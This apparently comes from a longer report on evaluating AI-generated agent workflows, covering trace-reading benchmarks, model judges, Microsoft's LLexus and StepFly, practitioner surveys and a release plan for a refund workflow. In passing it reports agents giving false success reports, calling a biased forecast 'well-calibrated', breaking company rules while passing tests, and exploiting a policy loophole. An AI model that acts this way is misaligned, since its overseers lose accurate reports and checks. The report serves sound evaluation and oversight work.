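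In *CatchBench*, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed the decisive step in about half of the runs. Strong models also disagree with each other. For one failed repair of a software library in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose step 16, while GPT-6.1 Sol and three other models chose step 83.

Finding every error in a trace is harder still. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces with 841 errors and asked models to locate each error and identify its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18 percent of the time on research tasks and 5 percent of the time on software tasks. Length was one obstacle. The software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process the longest ones.

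Accuracy also depends on what the reader sees and what it looks for. In TraceElephant, one reader found the right step in 30 percent of runs with the full trace, but in 17 percent when it saw only the agents' outputs. Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of the rules broken in each run. A program had derived these rules from the tools, the company policy and the run so far. In one run, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, and a check exposed the mistake by recounting them from the tool's reply. On customer-service runs, such checks raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30 to 43 percent. The checks can also mislead GPT-5. In another run, an agent falsely assumed that it had downloaded a file, but GPT-5 blamed a safety filter that blocked the agent much later.

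The method can matter as much as the model. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a system that first turned each trace into a graph found the exact step in 31 percent of runs on one dataset, while two simpler methods found it in 1 and 3 percent. All three used GPT-5.1. On Who&When, however, the system did about as well as the best simpler method.

Most of these runs come from agents that choose their own steps. The closest case to a fixed workflow is Flash, a system in Barke and colleagues' tests that follows written troubleshooting guides for cloud incidents. GPT-5 found the faulty step in 80 percent of Flash's failed runs without any added checks. Guessing would often succeed too, because these runs had a median of only three main steps, but a short, known sequence probably makes errors easier to find.

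Detecting that a run failed is also easier than finding the step responsible. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, the best models reached an F1 score of 70 percent for detecting failed software runs and 88 percent for runs in which an agent operated a computer. Poor results at locating errors are therefore stronger evidence against using traces to repair a workflow than against using them to accept or reject one.

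A trace is also an incomplete record of why a model acted. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many proprietary models don't disclose their reasoning, so the cause of a failure may lie in steps that the trace doesn't include. The trace still records tool calls, so a reader can see that a call to the date check is missing without knowing the model's reasoning.

This assumes that the software records the calls correctly. HAL's grader carries out the reference actions to determine the expected final state, and Liu found that 68 percent of 2,334 airline records contained these actions as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls but the record contained the complete correct sequence, so a trace reader would have credited the agent with the grader's actions.

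### A comparison of graders at Amazon

Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, tested how much seeing the trace helps a grader. They used 72 stored runs of two Amazon agents that answer questions about demand forecasts and deliveries. An expert had labeled each run on five points, including whether the database query and the choice of tools were correct. At least one fault was present in 33 of the runs.

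| Grader | What it sees | Faulty runs caught (of 33) | False alarms (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Evals, a model as judge | the full trace | 30 | 4 |
| PromptFoo, a model as judge | the reply and some added text | 29 | 19 |
| Agenta, fixed rules | text only | 33 | 39 |

Agenta caught every fault because it flagged every run. The two model judges caught almost the same number of faulty runs, but the judge without the trace raised nearly five times as many false alarms. It often couldn't check an answer against the data the tools returned. It also found only one of nine errors in tool choice, while the judge with the trace found eight.

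Both judges received the text of the database queries, and both caught 89 percent of the faulty ones. This suggests that access to the right information caused the difference on the other points, though the two products also use different instructions.

The graders also exposed mistakes by the expert, who had accepted nine faulty runs. In five, a query used a wrong filter but returned plausible results. In the other four, the agent called a forecast "well-calibrated" even though its numbers showed a consistent bias. The researchers changed these labels only after a grader objected, so any errors that both the expert and the graders missed remain. Excluding the nine runs changed the results little.

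An earlier part of the study measured whether a judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same run five times. On average, all five verdicts agreed in 92 percent of cases with PromptFoo and 82 percent with Strands Evals. The Strands average includes a small model that did badly at grading style. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the main comparison, agreement ranged from 80 to 100 percent depending on the question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such judges are useful during development but not reliable enough to approve or block a release automatically.

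### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A faulty test makes the same mistake every time. If a refund test requires a step named "check_date", it rejects every correct workflow that uses another name, even if it is run 100 times. The error doesn't necessarily cancel out when an evaluator compares two builders, because one may happen to use the expected name more often. HAL's ungraded conversations likewise hurt one agent far more than the other. Once someone finds such a fault, they can correct it and regrade all the stored runs, as Liu did.

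A trace reader's mistakes vary more from run to run. A judge may flag a missing approval in one trace but not in the next. If it is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of five readings is right 94 percent of the time. But some errors repeat, because a judge that misinterprets the refund policy will misapply it in every trace. More readings don't remove those errors, so someone has to check a sample of verdicts by hand, including those for runs the judge accepted.

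An evaluator can catch some faulty tests by first running them on workflows of known quality. A sound set of refund tests accepts variant A, which only rearranges the steps, and rejects variant B, which lacks the date check. The evaluator can also use these two workflows to catch a bad trace reader, but because a trace reader's errors vary, one correct verdict on each workflow is weak evidence that it will judge the next trace correctly.

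## How teams evaluate generated workflows in production

Companies publish little about how they check the workflows they run. Most evidence comes from the teams that built the systems and from interviews and surveys. One of the more informative accounts describes LLexus, the Microsoft incident-response system that prompted the WorkflowPerturb experiment.

### LLexus at Microsoft

When part of a cloud service fails, the engineer on duty usually follows a troubleshooting guide, a document that lists what to check and what to do next. *FixItFlow* (Walia, 2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers maintain over 50,000 of these guides and that more than 60,000 people use them each month. LLexus compiles a guide into a workflow through a series of language-model agents that select the tools, order the steps, fill in each step and validate the result. The workflow combines fixed tool calls with narrowly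 defined steps that need a model. An engineer reviews the workflow, and LLexus then runs the approved version on live incidents.

Kanda and colleagues, some of whom developed LLexus, have operated it for more than two years. They describe three kinds of routine change that often produce a workflow unlike the approved one:

- Someone runs LLexus again on the same guide. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the new workflow can have different steps.
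- The team switches to a newer model, sometimes because the provider is retiring the old one.
- A developer changes an agent's prompt, its list of tools or the code that connects the agents.

Each time LLexus produces a new workflow from a guide, an engineer has to decide whether it does the same job as the approved one or contains a silent error that could cause an outage. The earlier approval doesn't settle this because it covered only one of the graphs LLexus might produce from that guide. Kanda and colleagues tested automatic scores because, they say, manual review can't keep up with these changes.

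Teams can't base the decision on those scores alone. In the refund example, the recommended Chain F1 threshold would reject the harmless variant A and accept the defective variant B.

Two years of use suggest that the arrangement is practical, but they don't show how well it catches errors. The paper doesn't report how many workflows LLexus runs, how many the engineers reject or how often an approved one fails. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether the workflows were usually right or the reviewers caught most of the faults.

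### Why live incidents are a poor test

Testing a new workflow on a live incident is risky because a wrong step, such as restarting a healthy server, could make the outage worse. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison between two workflows, because once one has fixed the problem, the other can't be tested on it.

Evidence would also accumulate slowly. It takes 59 consecutive passes to show a failure rate below 5 percent. For an incident that occurs once a week, collecting them would take more than a year, and the team may well have changed the model by then.

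Diagnosis is easier to test than repair because it only reads data, so an evaluator can repeat it on old incidents if the logs still exist. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of a second Microsoft system. A model extracts a graph from a troubleshooting guide, the guide's author reviews the graph, and agents carry out the steps in the order it sets. With GPT-4.1, 94 percent of runs on 80 past incidents succeeded, meaning both the conclusion and the sequence of steps matched the engineers' answers.

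Requiring the same sequence is probably too strict. In a study of 92 guides, Mao and colleagues found that about 46 percent contained steps that could run at the same time, so the order of those steps doesn't matter. An agent that took steps in another order and reached the right diagnosis could still count as a failure. This may have hurt the two competing agents in the experiment, which had no graph to follow.

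For database queries, the same researchers tested functional equivalence instead. They accepted an extracted query template if it did the same thing as the reference, even with different spacing or variable names. Of 258 extractions, 251 passed.

A prototype of StepFly now runs hundreds of times a week for more than 70 teams. Mao and colleagues report that it has cut the median time to resolve an incident by about 34 percent. That figure doesn't measure how often the diagnosis is right. The prototype mainly reads data, and an engineer reviews each conclusion before acting on it, so a wrong diagnosis is more likely to waste time than to damage the service directly.

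*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) describes a way to compare a compiled workflow with the written procedure it came from, without using a live system. The compiler generates cases that cover the conditions in the procedure. One simulation then follows the procedure step by step and another follows the workflow, both without access to the right answers. In one example, the comparison showed that the workflow had missed a check on where a referral came from.

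Such a dry run can't find a mistake in the procedure itself, because both simulations would repeat it. This limitation matters for troubleshooting guides. Mao and colleagues concluded that most of the guides they studied weren't ready for automation. Unclear instructions, including conditions that nobody could measure, made up 37 percent of the problems. The original paper on the Microsoft system, *LLexus*, had also noted uneven quality and a reliance on unwritten knowledge. If a guide includes a condition such as "if traffic is high" without a number, neither the old workflow nor the new one has a definite right answer to match.

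### What practitioners report

In a 2025 survey covering 86 deployed agent systems, Pan and colleagues asked how teams check results. Only 31 people answered this question, and they could choose several methods. Seventy-four percent named human review, 52 percent a model as judge, and 42 percent rule-based checks. The percentage for rule-based checks is the survey's closest figure for automated tests.

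Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share that uses human checking could be from about 57 to 86 percent. According to the paper's abstract, 74 percent "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the question allowed several answers, so the responses can't show which method a team mainly relies on.

The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which used predefined workflows. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test cases with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. In regulated fields, some teams spent months collecting and labeling data for test cases. Feedback can also come late. An insurance team learned of errors only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

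As with LLexus, new models broke one team's existing workflows, so the team kept old models running alongside the new ones. This can postpone a decision about equivalence, but only until the provider retires the old model.

Teams that used a model as a judge always combined it with human review. In at least two cases, experts reviewed the judge's low-confidence answers, and the team also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

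In more recent interviews, reported in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff similarly wanted language models to help plan responses to attacks, with people keeping final responsibility. But security chiefs described automation as essential, because systems raise billions of alerts a day. Nobody can review every response at that volume. An engineer can review a fixed workflow once before it handles thousands of alerts, which is a strong practical reason to use one.

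These studies describe what teams do but don't measure how well it works. Human review may be common because it catches the most errors, or because automated tests are hard to build. Pan and colleagues also recruited participants partly through their own professional networks.

### Published guidance

hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, from the website of the AI engineer Hamel Husain, recommends two phases. In the first, the evaluator treats the system as a black box, sets a precise rule for success on each task, and notes where each failed run first went wrong. Once it is clear which workflows fail most often, the second phase examines their steps, such as the choice of tool, the arguments and the handling of empty results.

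The site suggests counting failures by the last step that worked and the first that failed. In its example, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and running it, and two occurred at another transition, so the team would start with the query.

This order saves effort because the team reads closely only where something fails. But the team could miss workflows that reach the right result in an unacceptable way, like the customer-service runs that broke company rules and still passed. The same page partly addresses this by recommending separate tests for authorization and required checks, since an otherwise correct tool call is wrong if the customer never approved it.

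Anthropic advises grading an agent's results instead of its path because, in its experience, agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, but Anthropic considers the result better for the customer. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns against fixed tool sequences for complex tasks, but it recommends that the evaluator judge whether the chosen steps were safe as well as successful.

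Graders that check results can also be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95 percent after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave it a less restrictive setup.

When the right result is objective, both Anthropic and hamel.dev prefer checks written in ordinary code, also called programmatic verifiers, to a model judge. The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* describes how businesses use these verifiers as they automate longer and more important tasks. A verifier for the refund workflow could compare the amount in the payment system with the amount on the order.

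The advice to grade results first rests on experience and examples. Neither Anthropic nor hamel.dev reports an experiment that compares it with another order. Anthropic's suggestion to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures also rests on experience and examples rather than a reported experiment. Starting this way is sensible early on, when most changes have large effects. But the tasks aren't a random sample, so passing them all doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

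The guidance is mainly about agents. The argument against copying one reference still applies to a fixed workflow, but an evaluator can also inspect every route through a fixed workflow before release.

### Failures in use

It is hard to find published post-mortems of generated workflows that reported success when the record was wrong. Lorica describes a database that stored nothing, but that failure happened in a benchmark, not a product. A test described on hamel.dev can catch false success messages. When a workflow cancels an order, the test checks that the order's status changed before the customer was told the cancellation had succeeded.

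*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a related production failure, in which a procedure for investigating servers that run out of memory could give a useful diagnosis but cause harm in the process. One step saves a copy of the program's memory, which can freeze the program for a while, so the server should first stop receiving customers' requests. In roughly six incidents a quarter, the memory was copied while the server was still handling requests.

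The developers then built a precondition into the workflow that blocks the copy until the server is out of service, and the number fell to zero. A grader that read only the finished diagnosis would probably have missed the error, since the memory copy looks much the same whether or not the server is in service. A static check for a path around the precondition would find it, and so would comparing the times in the server's logs.

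A workflow can also start failing after it has passed every test. An agent often queries a service for its available data fields before using it, but a compiled workflow may skip that call to save time. *TraceCompiler* (2026) warns that if the service later changes, an agent may adapt while the workflow silently does the wrong thing.

### A release decision for the refund workflow

Suppose the shop's model provider retires the model that reads customers' photographs. The shop has a builder regenerate the refund workflow for a newer model, and the new version has different steps from the approved one. The refund policy is unchanged, including the requirement that the manager approve refunds above $500.

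The shop starts with a static check that no path reaches the payment without the required checks and approvals. The check takes less than a second and would reject variant B but accept variant A, regardless of A's match score. The shop has no reason to test-run a workflow that already breaks a rule. Following the advice on hamel.dev would mean running the workflow first, but that advice is mainly for finding out why an existing system fails.

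The static check can't show whether the date step uses the right limit, so the shop next tests boundary cases: orders from 30 and 31 days ago and refunds of $500 and $501. It also tests a payment service that sends the money but doesn't confirm it, because a workflow that tries again would pay twice. The shop takes the expected answers from the written policy rather than the old workflow, which may have had the same mistake.

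The third stage is a sandbox with copies of the order records and a simulated payment service. The shop runs 300 randomly chosen past orders, none of which the builder has seen, and checks the final records. If all pass, the failure rate on orders like these is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. One failure would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent. If the builder then fixes the fault, the shop needs fresh orders for the next estimate.

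The shop tests the model that reads the photographs by running it 20 times on each of a few difficult ones. If the model mislabels a certain scratched item in one run out of ten, the error has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a single run, but only a 12 percent chance of not appearing in any of 20 runs.

After release, an employee reads 50 randomly chosen traces a month. If a change in the order service starts to corrupt 5 percent of refunds, the sample has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it corrupts 0.5 percent, the chance is 22 percent. To catch rare errors, the shop also needs a program that checks every payment each night against the order's date, amount and approval. If the program reads the original records, it can detect a late refund even when the workflow's log lists it as successful.

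The nightly program can't check whether a photograph showed a damaged item or the message to the customer was accurate, so the employee focuses on those when reading the traces. The shop turns each confirmed error into a test case for the next time it regenerates the workflow.
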